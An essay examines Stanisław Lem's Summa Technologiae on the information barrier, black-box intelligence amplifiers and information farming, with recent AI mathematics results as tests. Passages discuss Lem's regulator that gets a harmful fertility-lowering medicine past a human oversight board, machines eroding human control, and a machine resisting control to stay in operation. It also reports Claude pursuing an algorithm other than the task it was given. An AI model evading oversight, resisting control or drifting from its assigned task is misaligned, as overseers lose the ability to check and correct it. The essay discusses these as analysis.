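# Stanisław Lem's intellectronics and information breeding as an early vision of an intelligence explosion

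## The book, and why Lem expected science to run out of scientists

Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), the Polish novelist best known in English for *Solaris*, published *Summa Technologiae* in 1964. The title plays on Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*. The book's eight chapters discuss what technology could in principle achieve over centuries or longer, from simulated worlds to a redesigned human body. The fourth is about what Lem called intellectronics (spelled "intelectronics" in the English translation), the technology of artificial intelligence and of amplifying intelligence. Lem opens the chapter by arguing that science had grown exponentially for three hundred years and would soon run out of people to recruit.

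Lem described the problem in terms of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had named in the 1940s. Lem had already written *Dialogi* (1957), a book on what the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Lem, Stanisław* calls "cybernetic sociology". A system has feedback when its output returns as an input. Negative feedback reduces a disturbance, as a thermostat does, and positive feedback enlarges it. Homeostasis means keeping a balance while conditions change, and a system that does this is a homeostat. Lem counted shells, fangs and steady body heat among the products of homeostasis, and he saw technology as an artificial extension of the same tendency. An information channel carries messages from a source to a receiver, and its capacity is the most it can carry in a given time. Lem saw science as a channel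 that connects a civilization with the outside world and also with itself, since scientists study people and societies too.

### Which text the English edition follows

Lem Wiki's *Category:Summa Technologiae* lists Polish editions from 1964, 1967, 1974, 1984 and 2000. A Hungarian translation appeared in 1972 and a German one in 1976. The first complete English translation, by the media scholar Joanna Zylinska, came out only in 2013.

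Zylinska writes in her introduction that she translated the fourth edition, from 1974. That edition is the fourth if you count a second printing in 1964, but Author Wars' *Summa technologiae*, a bibliographic listing, describes a 1984 edition as the "4th extended" one and adds that it reuses the 1974 text. Either way, English readers have the book as Lem left it in 1974, and parts of it cannot come from the first edition. One note mentions intense but fruitless searches for free quarks, particles that the physicist Murray Gell-Mann named only in 1964. A note to chapter 4 cites a Soviet philosophy journal from 1966. "Today" in the English text may therefore mean any year from 1964 to 1974. The growth figures in chapter 4 probably date from the first edition, since the only source Lem names for them is from 1961, so it seems fair to count his forecasts from 1964.

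### How science outgrows its supply of people

Lem's argument starts from a feedback loop between science and industry. Scientists hand their discoveries to technologists, and when a discovery proves useful in industry, more research follows on the same line. Research may continue even when industry has no use for its results, so little slows the loop down. Lem admits that he has simplified the relationship. He thinks this positive feedback has driven science since the Industrial Revolution, which he dates unusually early, to the seventeenth century.

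Lem measures the result by counting specialist journals, whose number had doubled every fifteen years. This growth is exponential, meaning that the larger a thing is, the faster it grows. A bacterial colony grows this way only briefly, until its surroundings limit it. Science was the only process Lem knew of that had grown exponentially for three centuries.

The figures come at least partly from Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale. Lem's note to the passage cites Price's *Science Since Babylon* (1961), preceded by "E.g." Lem also borrowed Price's explanation of the growth, repeating its language of births and population almost word for word. In a sentence quoted in *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (Press, 2013), Price had said that each advance generates new ones at a steady birth rate, so that births are proportional to the existing population of discoveries.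 Price later offered a mechanism in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965). The average paper attracts about one citation a year and it takes about twelve citations to make a new paper, so the stock of papers grows by roughly 8 percent a year.

Information needs people to process it, and here Lem brings in the channel. The number of scientists sets its capacity. More scientists produce more information, which takes still more scientists to handle, and society keeps adding them as an engineer adds lines in parallel. Eventually there are no more candidates. Lem calls this point the information barrier, or the "megabyte bomb". He expected every inhabitant of the Earth to be a scientist within about fifty years if the pace held, which is absurd, so the curve had to bend. He placed the bend thirty to seventy years ahead, that is, between 1994 and 2034. (The later end of that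 range falls twenty years after the date on which everybody would already be a scientist. Lem does not comment on this.)

He thought he could see early signs. Röntgen's discovery of X-rays had drawn a considerable part of the world's physicists to the subject, while equally important discoveries in Lem's day attracted a fraction of a percent of physicists. He expected technology to falter only after another hundred years or so, because industry could keep applying existing theory that it had not yet used. Lem cites an estimate that technology improves by 6 percent a year worldwide, a rate that already left much of humanity in need. With the population still rising, he argued, slower improvement would mean decline.

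The matter is more urgent because a civilization has to learn how to use a new source of energy before the old one runs out, and the learning itself consumes energy. Lem writes that if coal and oil had run out at the end of the nineteenth century, people would hardly have developed nuclear technology by the middle of the twentieth, because the first steps took enormous amounts of power. A society that learns too slowly may run out of usable energy even with plenty of untapped energy around it.

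### Working the numbers

Lem puts the number of journals worldwide at about 100,000 and predicts a million by 2000. Doubling every fifteen years would give only about 530,000 by then, because the 36 years from 1964 to 2000 contain 2.4 doublings, a 5.3-fold increase. Starting from 1974 would give about 330,000. Even from 1964, the number would not reach a million until around 2014. Lem may have borrowed a round figure, since doubling every fifteen years means a tenfold increase about every fifty, and a curve that stood at 100,000 in 1950 would reach a million around 2000.

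Lem's starting figure of a million journals was also wrong. Price's curve counts every journal ever founded, as Lehigh University's *Number of Journals* and Goodstein's *The Big Crunch* (1994) both explain, and many of those had closed long before. Price used 30,000 active journals as an example in 1965. In *Science* that year, he referred to "the alleged 35,000 journals now current" and considered a very large fraction of them background noise, in a passage reprinted in *In Truth, The 'Flood' Of Scientific Literature Is Only A Myth*. Mabe (2003), in *The growth and number of journals*, counted about 16,000 titles for 2001. Press gives more than 23,000 for 2006, including the social sciences and humanities. Lem's figure was forty to sixty times too high, though counts vary with what is accepted as a journal.

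Lem's estimate of fifty years is also too short. He has the number of scientists doubling every ten years, which multiplies it by 32 in fifty years. To match a world population of a little over three billion by then, the number of scientists in 1964 would have had to be about 100 million. UNESCO surveys that Mabe cites found five to six million researchers at the start of the 2000s. If the count started at one million and the population stayed fixed, scientists would equal the population after about 116 years. Price himself estimated that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away, in a 1963 passage that Today in Science History reproduces.

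Endless growth is still impossible, because anything that grows faster than the population it recruits from must eventually hit the limit. The wrong inputs only change when that happens.

A different pair of figures matters more for what follows. While scientists double every ten years, Lem says, discoveries double only every thirty. If S stands for the number of scientists and D for the number of discoveries, then after t years S has grown by a factor of 2^(t/10) and D by a factor of 2^(t/30), so that

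D/D₀ = (S/S₀)^(1/3)

The number of discoveries grows as the cube root of the number of scientists. Over thirty years, the number of scientists doubles three times, growing eightfold, while the number of discoveries only doubles. The number of discoveries per scientist therefore halves every fifteen years.

Lem names no specific source for the thirty-year figure. As evidence he offers the dusty dissertations in university archives, none of which, he claims, has led to even a partially useful result. Price's rule is milder. The square root of the total number of authors produces about half of the literature, so in a country with a million publishing scientists, a thousand of them write half the papers and probably 70 to 80 percent of what is important. If the total number of authors doubles every ten years, this core doubles every twenty. Lem's cube root deserves limited weight because it relates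 two trends over time. It does not show how much more eight times as many scientists would have found in the same year, with the same instruments and the same open problems.

Taken at face value, though, it suggests how fast discoveries would grow at the barrier. If recruitment can only keep pace with a population growing by 2 percent a year, discoveries grow by about two thirds of a percent a year and take roughly a century to double. This fits Lem's wording, since he expected the barrier to hinder the growth of theory but not to stop it.

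### Has the curve bent?

Price thought the slowdown had already begun. He wrote in 1965 that scientific manpower and literature in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling short of the old trend since about 1950. Growth that meets a ceiling normally takes about three doubling periods to go from unrestricted to saturated, so he expected a virtual breakdown within 30 to 45 years of 1950. But he also expected developing countries to keep the world total doubling at its usual rate.

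The forecast about the world total has held up better. According to the Future of Life Institute's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, Goodstein argued in 1994 that the crunch had come, yet science went on growing exponentially. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, put the doubling time of the literature at twelve years and call the growth "virtually uninterrupted". Lem treated the Earth as a single pool of recruits and seems to have underestimated how much of it was still untapped. His forecast window runs until 2034, but well within it the literature was still doubling slightly faster than the journals in his figures.

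His claim about discoveries is harder to test. The number of papers can grow while discoveries per scientist fall, so paper counts are not a reliable measure of discoveries.

### Why not simply choose what to study?

Lem himself raises the obvious objection that a limit on the number of scientists need not change a civilization so much. Scientists have always neglected some phenomena, and with sensible planning the important fields would still have many experts.

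Lem answers that nobody can tell beforehand which research will matter. He reads the history of science as showing that new technology has almost always come from "pure" research with no practical aim. Whether scientists or politicians choose the research is secondary, since either may choose wrongly. He compares science to a lottery with a million tickets, a thousand of them winners. A group that buys every ticket collects every prize, but one that buys only half may win nothing.

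The arithmetic in this comparison is poor. Someone who buys half a million of those tickets at random can expect about 500 prizes, give or take 16 or so, and the chance of getting none is smaller than one in 10^300. The comparison works better if the prizes lie in clusters, so that closing a whole field loses all of its winners together, or if a few prizes count for far more than the rest. A planner who funds half of all fields, chosen at random, has a 50% chance of missing any particular discovery. If that discovery is the next source of energy, the 500 or so others would do little to make up for the loss.

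Lem's next argument is stronger than the one about the lottery. In the past, people failed to study a thing mostly because they did not know it existed; nobody could have looked for penicillin in a patient's blood before penicillin was known. Past the barrier, Lem expects, scientists will often know which chain of preliminary studies might lead to a result but have no one to carry them out. He compares scientists to a line of people walking into a widening field. The gaps between neighbours stay the same as long as newcomers keep joining, and grow when they stop.

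His own figures weaken his argument here. If discoveries follow the cube root of the number of scientists, a civilization that cut its scientists by half would lose only about a fifth of its discoveries. Price's concentrated core also weakens the argument, at least if one can recognize the core in advance. Lem could reply that it matters which fifth is lost, and that nobody can choose it. That seems right, but the danger is then of missing particular, possibly very important, discoveries rather than of a general crisis of science.

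### Three outcomes of the game with Nature

Lem describes what happens at the barrier as a game between a civilization and Nature, which the civilization can win, draw or lose. He does not claim that these outcomes cover every possibility. He says a civilization cannot win or draw without cybernetics.

A civilization that loses has to specialize. When it runs short of scientists, it gives up some fields, then runs short in those that remain and gives up more. The sciences depend on each other, so a cut in physics eventually hurts chemistry and medicine. Lem imagines civilizations that can withstand disturbances in their star but not an epidemic, or that have stopped studying their own history and so have no memory of it. He calls the process "speciation" because civilizations that abandon different fields would diverge as species do. Early choices become harder to reverse, and a society might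 end up restricting births or the choice of profession. Lem expects rises and falls over hundreds of years and does not equate this defeat with extinction.

In a draw, the civilization withdraws. It already has enough energy for millions of years and sees that it can never learn everything about Nature, so it builds "a world within a world", an artificial reality with its own feedbacks, and lives inside it. Lem calls this "encystment", after the way an organism seals itself in a shell. He insists that, unlike perpetual motion, it violates no law of nature. In a note to his chapter on life in space, he explains that he took such isolation as his leading hypothesis for why astronomers see no trace of other civilizations.

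To win, a civilization would need channels of unlimited capacity, and to get them it would have to rebuild science. Lem sees two ways to do this. One is the intelligence amplifier, a machine that multiplies a person's power to solve problems and would soon surpass the people working with it. The other is information breeding, which would extract theories from Nature without any brain, human or electronic.

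Making up for the shortage of human scientists with large numbers of artificial ones would postpone the crisis without ending it. Lem calls this "a rather traditional solution". It would add researchers but leave the structure of science unchanged, so more researchers would still produce more information, which would in turn require more researchers. The number of artificial scientists cannot grow forever either.

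He gives no figures for this, but we can calculate some from his growth rates. If the need for researchers doubles every ten years, a machine workforce a thousand times the size of the human one would delay the crisis by about a century, and one a million times the size would delay it by two. A thousand years of such doublings would require 10^30 times as many researchers. By the cube-root rule, a thousandfold increase in researchers also comes with only ten times as many discoveries. The conclusion therefore follows from Lem's premises, although a century or two is a long delay given that he expected the crisis within seventy years. It also assumes that the artificial scientists are roughly as good as the human ones. Lem treated machines that think better than scientists as a separate case.

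## Intellectronics: building a machine more intelligent than its builder

The idea of an intelligence amplifier came from the English psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) used a crane to explain amplification. The driver's push on the lever only controls the flow of energy from coal or some other fuel, which lifts the load. An amplifier of this kind lets a small input direct a large supply that already exists.

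Ashby thought that intelligence could work the same way, because he took problem solving to be largely a matter of "appropriate selection". Solving a crossword means selecting the one right arrangement of letters from all the possible ones, and a child who names an object in a test selects one word from all words. A person with a limited power of selection can use it to build a device that selects much more. Keeping a water bath at the right temperature may take 36,500 corrections a year, each a one-bit choice between warmer and cooler. If building a thermostat to do this takes 1,000 bits of selection, it amplifies the builder's selection about 36 times over a year.

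Chance can serve as the fuel, as coal does for an engine. One part of a machine runs through states at random while another part rejects them until a suitable one turns up, and then keeps it. Ashby believed that brains develop partly in this way. The genes cannot specify an adult brain in detail, so they specify a simpler mechanism, which forms the rest out of random variation and experience. He suggested that people could now do something similar on purpose, and perhaps build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society.

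Lem credits Ashby with the first realistic proposal for such a machine and puts its IQ at 10,000. Industrial machinery makes a worker about a hundred times as strong, and Lem applies the same multiplier to an average IQ of 100. The result can only be a figure of speech, because IQ is not a ratio scale. A score gives a person's standing among other people, and someone who scores 140 is not 40 percent more intelligent than the average in any measurable sense. With the usual standard deviation of 15 points, 10,000 would lie 660 standard deviations above the mean. Lem gives 180 to 190 as the highest score anyone reaches, which is roughly what the scale allows, since the highest of three billion normally distributed scores should be about 190. That maximum depends on the size of the population and doesn't indicate how much more intelligent a mind could be.

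### The designer's paradox and the black box

The builder of an intelligence amplifier has to make something more intelligent than himself. Lem argues that the usual method, in which an engineer writes out a plan of action for the machine, cannot do this because the plan fixes in advance how intelligent the machine can be. He compares the task to lifting yourself by your own hair with a hundred-kilo weight tied to your feet.

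The paradox does not hold for single skills. Lem mentions chess programs that played like an average player, and adds that he could not play that well. A programmer can write down rules for searching through moves, and a machine that applies them a million times faster than a person may find moves the programmer would have missed. The paradox is more convincing for general intelligence, because nobody knew what rules to write down.

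Lem's solution is to drop the requirement for a theory first. The amplifier could be a black box, a device that turns inputs into the right outputs though nobody knows how it works. He describes an engineer who refuses to jump over a ditch until he has measured gravity and the strength of his muscles and worked out the mechanics of the movement. A less orthodox person simply jumps. The jumper's brain carries out processes equivalent to the engineer's calculations, but he could not write them down, because that would mean translating nerve signals into symbols. Lem wants the amplifier to work the same way, without ever putting its method into words.

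Lem also offers an experiment with ciliates, single-celled organisms that will swallow powdered iron along with their food. A magnet outside the aquarium then affects how they swim, so the colony has an input (the magnetic field) and an output (the movement), even though the experimenter does not know how a ciliate works inside. He suggests that colloids or electric currents in chemical solutions might also work.

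Lem wanted an intelligent machine but had no method for building one. He admits that such trials had led to no breakthrough and that he does not know what the ciliates could be used for. His best evidence that black boxes can be intelligent is the human brain, which took evolution billions of years, and he rules out waiting for a second evolution on that scale.

Engineers now train AI systems with a program that adjusts billions of numbers, step by step, so that the system's outputs improve. They never write the rules by which the finished system answers. Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, credits Lem with anticipating deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks. Brown points to Lem's interest in perceptrons, early networks that learned to recognize simple shapes, and to his preference for devices that work "more or less" over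 strictly logical ones. Lem does seem to have been right about the general approach. He was less accurate about the material, because he looked mainly to chemistry and living cells, while trained networks run on ordinary digital computers. He was also less accurate in thinking that a black box could not have an algorithm. The owner of a trained network can read every number in it. Researchers have worked out how some parts of these networks function, but nobody can fully explain how a large one reaches its answers.

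Lem thought people would remain ignorant of how the box worked mainly because they had no need to know. But his own main example gives a good reason why they might need to know.

### The regulator and the tooth-decay medicine

The example grew out of a proposal by the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer for a "homeostatic" steel mill, whose automatic brain would adjust production to prices, supplies and demand. Beer left the larger decisions to a board of owners. Lem replies that the brain would make moral decisions anyway, such as laying off workers when the mill runs better without them, and that it might bankrupt every competitor by doing its job well. One remedy would be a higher black box that regulates the whole economy and makes the lower ones comply with labour law, fair competition and full employment.

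Lem imagines that this regulator has brought the economy into balance after many crises, and then calculates that population growth will lower the standard of living. It also has data on a harmless chemical that reduces the number of days a year on which a woman can conceive from more than a hundred to several. The effective course is to add the chemical to the water supply in secret, because people who knew about it would drink from wells. Lem allows for two safeguards. The program requires the regulator to publish every change it plans, and a human advisory board can stop it. In this case, the board blocks the plan.

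The board fails to stop another measure. A medicine against tooth decay happens to cause a genetic mutation that lowers fertility only in combination with a second mutation, which a popular baldness remedy has already spread. The regulator has no information about genes, but it detects a correlation between use of the tooth medicine and slower population growth, and notifies the board. The board's scientists test the medicine on animals that have not been given the baldness remedy, and conclude that it does not affect fertility. The regulator then promotes the medicine by every available means, and the birth rate eventually falls.

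This story involves no deception. The duty to report fails because the regulator has already passed on all the information it has, and the board fails because it looks for the cause in only one medicine. Lem adds that after a hundred years the side effect of prosperity might be a short tail on every sixth child, or a less intelligent population, since intelligent people are harder to regulate.

The details of the example are not very convincing. The correlation could hardly appear until both mutations were common, and a board that knew of it could study the birth records of people who took the medicine. Lem concedes that the example is primitive but thinks the thalidomide affair, in which a sedative caused birth defects, makes it plausible. No machine was involved in that affair, so part of the problem is that people act on incomplete knowledge.

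But a regulator of this kind makes the problem worse. The board can forbid only what it recognizes as harmful, so if the regulator keeps searching after every refusal, the measure that finally gets through will tend to be one whose harm the board cannot see.

Lem concludes that machine rule over a society is possible but undesirable. He would use machines for separate administrative tasks and for simulating social processes. Later in the chapter, under the heading "Doubts and Antinomies", he is much less sure that people could limit machines to these uses.

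### Three answers, and the gnostic machine

Lem considers three answers to whether machine thinking can surpass human intellect. One is that it cannot, perhaps because only natural evolution can produce a mind, or because protein makes a better brain than any other material. He finds this very improbable. Evolution formed the human mind about a million years ago by selecting for a few traits, so he regards human beings as rather ordinary among the intelligences that could exist.

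Another possibility, which Lem rejects, is that machines will surpass people only as a teacher surpasses pupils. People would then understand what the machines were doing and keep control, just as children can follow Euclid's geometry although they would never have invented it. Lem accepts the remaining possibility, that machines will also produce results people cannot grasp. He gives no separate argument for it and takes it to follow once the comparison with the teacher fails. Strictly, it follows only if his list of possibilities is complete, and he says he does not know whether it is. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether people could understand a machine's theories.

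Lem thought Ashby's amplifier would not produce any theories. It could weigh far more options than a person, which helps someone choosing between known paths. But a scientist sometimes has to guess that a path exists, as with Lem's example of the idea of quantizing physical processes. Lem calls a machine that could do this a gnostic machine. Principia Cybernetica Web's encyclopedia entry *Intelligence* makes the same division. It treats drawing distinctions as the creative part of intelligence and choosing among the things distinguished as the other part, which is the part Ashby largely dealt with.

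Ashby could reply that a theory is also one item in a set, since any theory that fits on a page of 3,000 characters is among the roughly 10^4,431 pages that one can type with thirty symbols. But this helps little, as his own example of searching for one particular atom among the 10^73 in the visible universe shows. Testing a million atoms a second would take more than 10^57 centuries, while repeatedly asking which half of the remainder contains the atom, at one question a second, would take just over four minutes. Halving would find the page of theory in about four hours, but nobody can say which half of all possible pages contains the right theory without already knowing a good deal about it. Ashby states in *What is an intelligent machine* that selection can do better than chance only as a result of information received and processed. A gnostic machine would need some source of information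 about which ideas are promising, and Lem admits that he cannot sketch one even briefly.

### Can people read what the machine finds?

Lem expects the trouble to come with theories of very complex systems. Physicists can study atoms, nuclei and solid bodies separately. In a society, sometimes an individual and sometimes the mass of people determines what happens, so a theory has to account for a great many variables at once. A gnostic machine might produce such a theory as a system of equations in an unfamiliar language, with single terms too large for a person to hold in memory. Lem also points out how long reading takes, since a bacterium would divide hundreds of times while somebody read a transcript of its genetic information.

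The machine could simplify the theory, but Lem believes that every simplification would lose some of the content and still be too complicated. He recalls the tale of a sage who brings a king a library on the backs of camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, then a few large books carried by a slave, and each time it is too much. He gives no argument that simplification must always fail in this way. Earlier in the chapter, he remarks that no living person understands all the devices of modern civilization, although society as a whole does. Dividing a long theory among many people might help in the same way.

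Mathematics now offers a test. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents faster methods for two old problems, finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. For n numbers or points, the textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps, and many computer scientists had assumed that no method could beat those exponents. The new methods take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. The practical gain is tiny (for a list of a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.02), but the results refute both assumptions.

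Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, discovered the underlying algorithm. An employee had asked it to verify and improve some constructions in cryptography, but it developed the algorithm instead, in a session of 16 million output tokens (pieces of text) without human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then figured out how the algorithm worked, simplified it and extended it to other problems. They replaced one of Claude's steps with results that specialists already knew. Nothing important seems to have been lost in the process.

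Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, made the argument simpler still, with the help of a large group of AI agents that looked for simplifications. Their proof starts from an identity that anyone with school algebra can check. If p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂, then

Σⱼ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂

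where j runs from 1 to 3. The left side uses seven products to compute a sum of two, which looks like a bad bargain. The saving comes from choosing the x's and y's so that six of the seven products serve many different sums at once. This version gives weaker exponents, so Lem was right that a simplification can cost something. But both problems still fall below the old limits, and a person can follow why.

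His point about reading time has better support. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents took eleven days to write the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved in the 1990s. Anthropic says the proof has 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of code. Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take about 450 days. People instead rely on independent checking programs, which can establish that the proof is correct without anyone reading all of it.

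Shorter proofs can also pile up. In the blog post *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher reports spending so long on an AI-generated proof that other work fell behind, and mentions a colleague who has a stock of such proofs but no time to write them up. This resembles Lem's information barrier more than his unreadable theory, since each proof is readable but there aren't enough readers.

Theorems test only part of what Lem claimed. Claude wrote in the language of mathematicians and built on methods they had published decades earlier, whereas Lem's reader has to learn the language from scratch. A proof also divides into lemmas that people can check one at a time, but a theory of the systems Lem had in mind, in which almost everything affects everything else, may not divide this way. A program can verify a theorem because its statement is exact, while a theory of society has to be compared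 with what societies do, which takes years and rarely gives a clear result. A large trained network that predicts well may be a closer match for Lem's unreadable theory, because people can test its predictions but cannot read it as they read a proof.

### What is left for the human controller

If people cannot judge a machine's results themselves, they might use a second machine to check the first. Lem considers this for an economy run by machine coordinators, with regional ones at the bottom and a planetary one at the top. The coordinators' decisions about investment, research and energy will conflict, and people will have to settle the disputes. The disputes involve more variables than a person can handle, so people consult other machines. Those may also give different answers, because each weights the conflicting interests slightly differently. A person can then only toss a coin, which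 in Ashby's terms turns the human being from a selector into a random generator.

Lem argues that the coordinators are worth building only if they handle more variables than a person can, but then no person can form an independent view of the result. He writes that a law against machines too complex for human control would be "pure fiction" because a growing economy would keep needing them.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, which the dilemma doesn't account for. The programs that check Claude's proof of Fermat's theorem are far simpler than the system that wrote it, and people can examine how they work. When two machines disagree, people can also use the disagreement to decide where to look, which is more useful than tossing a coin. Economic plans are harder to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the rejected plan. Lem's argument is strongest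 for decisions like these, whose effects appear slowly and have many causes.

He then supposes that the machine only advises and people make every final decision. Whenever they reject its advice, the machine's alternative proves to have been better, since it took more into account. After a few painful lessons humanity behaves like an obedient child, although the machine has never imposed anything. Lem assumes that people can tell which choice was better, but his story of the tooth-decay medicine gives some reason to doubt this. They would notice steady prices and full employment long before they noticed side effects like the tails in that story. After a run of visible successes, they might come to trust the machine even where they cannot check it.

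None of this requires a hostile machine. Lem calls the revolt of thinking machines an old satanic myth and writes that no amplifier will turn into an "Electronic Antichrist". He does not expect artificial people either, just as physicists can turn mercury into gold but do not bother to. His coordinators take over one field after another because a complex society needs more regulation. He argues that this is not greed, because egoism and the desire for power belong only to persons. He allows that very complex machines might develop some sort of personality, utterly unlike a human one, and that there may be dangers nobody could yet imagine.

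The argument about egoism does not settle the matter, because a machine could resist control without any humanlike desire if staying in operation helped it carry out its task. Lem comes close to this point when he discusses Beer's steel mill. Beer had modelled the mill on a living organism, for which survival is the only value. Lem therefore asks whether it may "devour" its competitors and whether it should rebuild itself to make plastic once nobody needs steel, but he does not ask the same about the coordinators.

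## Information breeding: growing theories without a scientist

Lem described his other way past the information barrier in chapter 7, "The Creation of Worlds", and called it *hodowla informacji*. *Hodowla* is the ordinary Polish word for raising animals or growing bacteria, and the English translation uses "information farming". Lem proposed letting scientific theories grow out of facts in containers of chemicals, much as an animal grows out of an egg, without a person or a computer working them out.

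For Lem, a useful theory starts from known facts and yields predictions that people can check. It can cover a whole class of phenomena only because it leaves nearly everything out. A model that included every detail of one Mr. Smith, down to his meeting with his aunt yesterday, would be a copy of Mr. Smith and of little use for understanding anyone else. Lem compares a theory to a blurred photograph. It doesn't distinguish Smith from Brown, but a Martian who wants to know what people look like would learn more from it than from a sharp portrait. A farm therefore has to produce correct predictions and determine which details it can drop.

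### Why Lem did not want an electronic brain

Lem rejects the obvious plan, an "electric superbrain" with artificial senses, because he thinks the brain is a poor model for this job. A skier's brain controls a great many variables at once during a slalom, almost all of them unconsciously, but a mathematician working on a proof handles far fewer. Mathematicians can follow long chains of reasoning only by relying on their notation, as a blind person follows a fence. Adding more scientists doesn't remove the limit, because one person still has to formulate the solution. Lem points out that even the most universal theories contain few variables and are universal because they apply to many cases.

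Lem prefers the fertilized egg as a model. He estimates that a mature organism contains about 10^25 bits of information at the molecular level. Chemists who tried to write out its development, reaction by reaction, would run out of room even if they covered all the land and oceans with formulas. The egg develops without them, so nobody needs the formulas to get the organism. In *Existential Technologies*, Konior quotes Lem as saying of the language of heredity that "by creating everything, it understands nothing". Lem sees the same thing in astronomy, where several bodies that attract one another follow their paths even though astronomers have no general formula for them.

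The egg shows how much can follow from a short set of instructions. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, and Lem's figure for the organism is more than 10^15 times larger. Physics, chemistry and the surroundings account for the difference. But an egg's computation solves only the problem of making its own kind of organism, and the egg took billions of years to evolve.

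Lem's complaint about the brain's narrow span of attention doesn't apply to computers in general, since an electronic machine need not have that limit. His case against computers depends more on a calculation.

### Five variables or six?

Lem says a machine performing a million operations a second can go through all the values of five variables within two hours. With six variables, this would take thirty thousand such machines several dozen years. He concludes that no system, natural or artificial, could deal with more than several dozen variables that have no known connection with each other, even if it were as large as the "Metagalaxy", roughly the observable universe.

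These figures don't agree if read literally. Two hours at that speed is 7.2 billion operations, so if every variable has the same number of values, each must have about 93. A sixth variable would then multiply the work by 93, so one machine could finish in about eight days.

The figures agree well if the search is through possible rules instead. If each variable is a yes or a no, five variables have 2^5 = 32 combinations. A rule that predicts one further yes-or-no fact must give an answer for every combination, so there are 2^32 possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. Checking them at a million a second takes 72 minutes. Six variables have 64 combinations and 2^64 possible rules, which is 4.3 billion times as many. Thirty thousand machines would need about 20 years to check them, or 33 years if the five-variable search took the full two hours.

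This reading also fits the context. Just before the calculation, Lem cites a paper on automatic theory formation by the computer scientist Saul Amarel. The title of another Amarel paper, *On the Automatic Formation of a Computer Program which Represents a Theory* (1962), suggests that the object of such a search is a rule rather than a set of values. Lem probably took the figures from this kind of work and described them loosely, though the slip could also be the translator's.

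His upper limit of "several dozen" variables fits less well. Nine yes-or-no variables already allow about 10^154 rules, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, so searching through all the rules becomes hopeless before ten variables. "Several dozen" is closer to the limit for combinations of values, since forty variables with 93 values each have about 10^79 combinations. Lem may have conflated the two counts.

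Either way, exhaustive search would quickly fail for a farm as well as for a computer. Lem answers that Nature doesn't search this way. An organism works through levels such as cells and organs, each of which runs partly on its own, and it never regulates its individual electrons.

### Information that represents something

Communications engineers measure the information in a message by how improbable the message is among all those that could have arrived. Lem calls this selective information. By this measure, a hundred-letter sentence from a newspaper contains as much information as one from Einstein. Structural information concerns what the sentence describes and how well it represents the world.

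In Lem's example, a fly leaves a smudge on the sentence "boron is a chemical element", which now reads "moron is a chemical element". This raises the selective information, because naming one of about a hundred elements takes 6.6 bits, while picking one word from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6. But it lowers the structural information, because there is no such element. An information farm that selected sentences for their selective information would therefore fill up with nonsense.

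Lem gives no formula for structural information and uses the term somewhat inconsistently. Sometimes it depends on how improbable the described situation is, and sometimes on whether the description is correct. The second meaning is the main one that applies to the farm, because the farm selects by comparing predictions with events.

Selection alone is not enough to produce this kind of information. If a riverbed has a series of barriers with round holes, only round stones get through, but the stones don't represent anything beyond themselves. Lem contrasts this with a game in which children wearing capes in various shades of grey run along a dark grey hallway while a marksman shoots peas at them through a window. Children who get through pass their capes on to the next group. After several rounds most of the capes are dark grey, so anyone looking at them could guess the colour of the walls.

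In biology, the organism best adapted to its environment survives. On the farm, Lem wants the survivor to be whatever expresses the environment best.

### From one pendulum to a law

Lem describes the apparatus in general terms, but a pendulum, which he mentions only in passing, shows how it might work.

Scientists begin by choosing the variables in the usual way. For a pendulum one metre long, these might be the length, the weight of the bob and the width of the swing. The scientists then encode this information in large molecules, which Lem calls carriers, that can grow by attaching material from the liquid around them. The New Inquiry's *The Art of Conjecturing* describes the carriers as microorganisms, but Lem suggests synthetic polymers. A carrier has to be "isodynamic", Lem's term for changing over time in step with the phenomenon. A model of an egg built from little spheres is not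 isodynamic, because it may contain the same information as the egg but will never develop.

Several trillion carriers, all known to start off in the right direction, go into the first container. The pendulum takes two seconds to swing out and back. Some carriers also complete their cycle in two seconds, while others take 1.9 or 2.2 seconds and gradually fall out of step with it.

Each container has a "sieve", a device with instruments pointed at the real pendulum. The sieve converts every reading into a wave of tiny specks whose molecular structure encodes the pendulum's position at that moment. Carriers that have reached the matching state bind to the specks and settle out, much as antibodies bind to antigens. Only these carriers move on to the next container and the next reading. The carriers left at the end are a working model of this one pendulum. Chemists know what these carriers were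 originally made of, so they can produce more of them.

Other batches model other pendulums. A 25-centimetre pendulum takes one second to swing back and forth, a four-metre one takes four, and some have heavier bobs. Lem imagines carriers for all seven hundred million phenomena in a class.

A second generation of carriers then models the first generation instead of the pendulums, and different carriers leave out different variables. Carriers that omit the length soon make wrong predictions and disappear. Carriers that omit the weight of the bob do just as well, because the weight does not affect the timing. If the survivors all have practically the same structure, Lem says that a theory of the class has "crystallized". In this example, the theory would be that the time of a swing grows with the square root of the length. If the survivors still differ, the selection starts again.

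Whether the theory also leaves out the width of the swing depends on which pendulums people put in. Width hardly affects the timing of small swings, but a pendulum that swings out 90 degrees to each side takes 18 percent longer per swing than one that swings only slightly. A farm given only small swings would produce a theory that failed for large ones.

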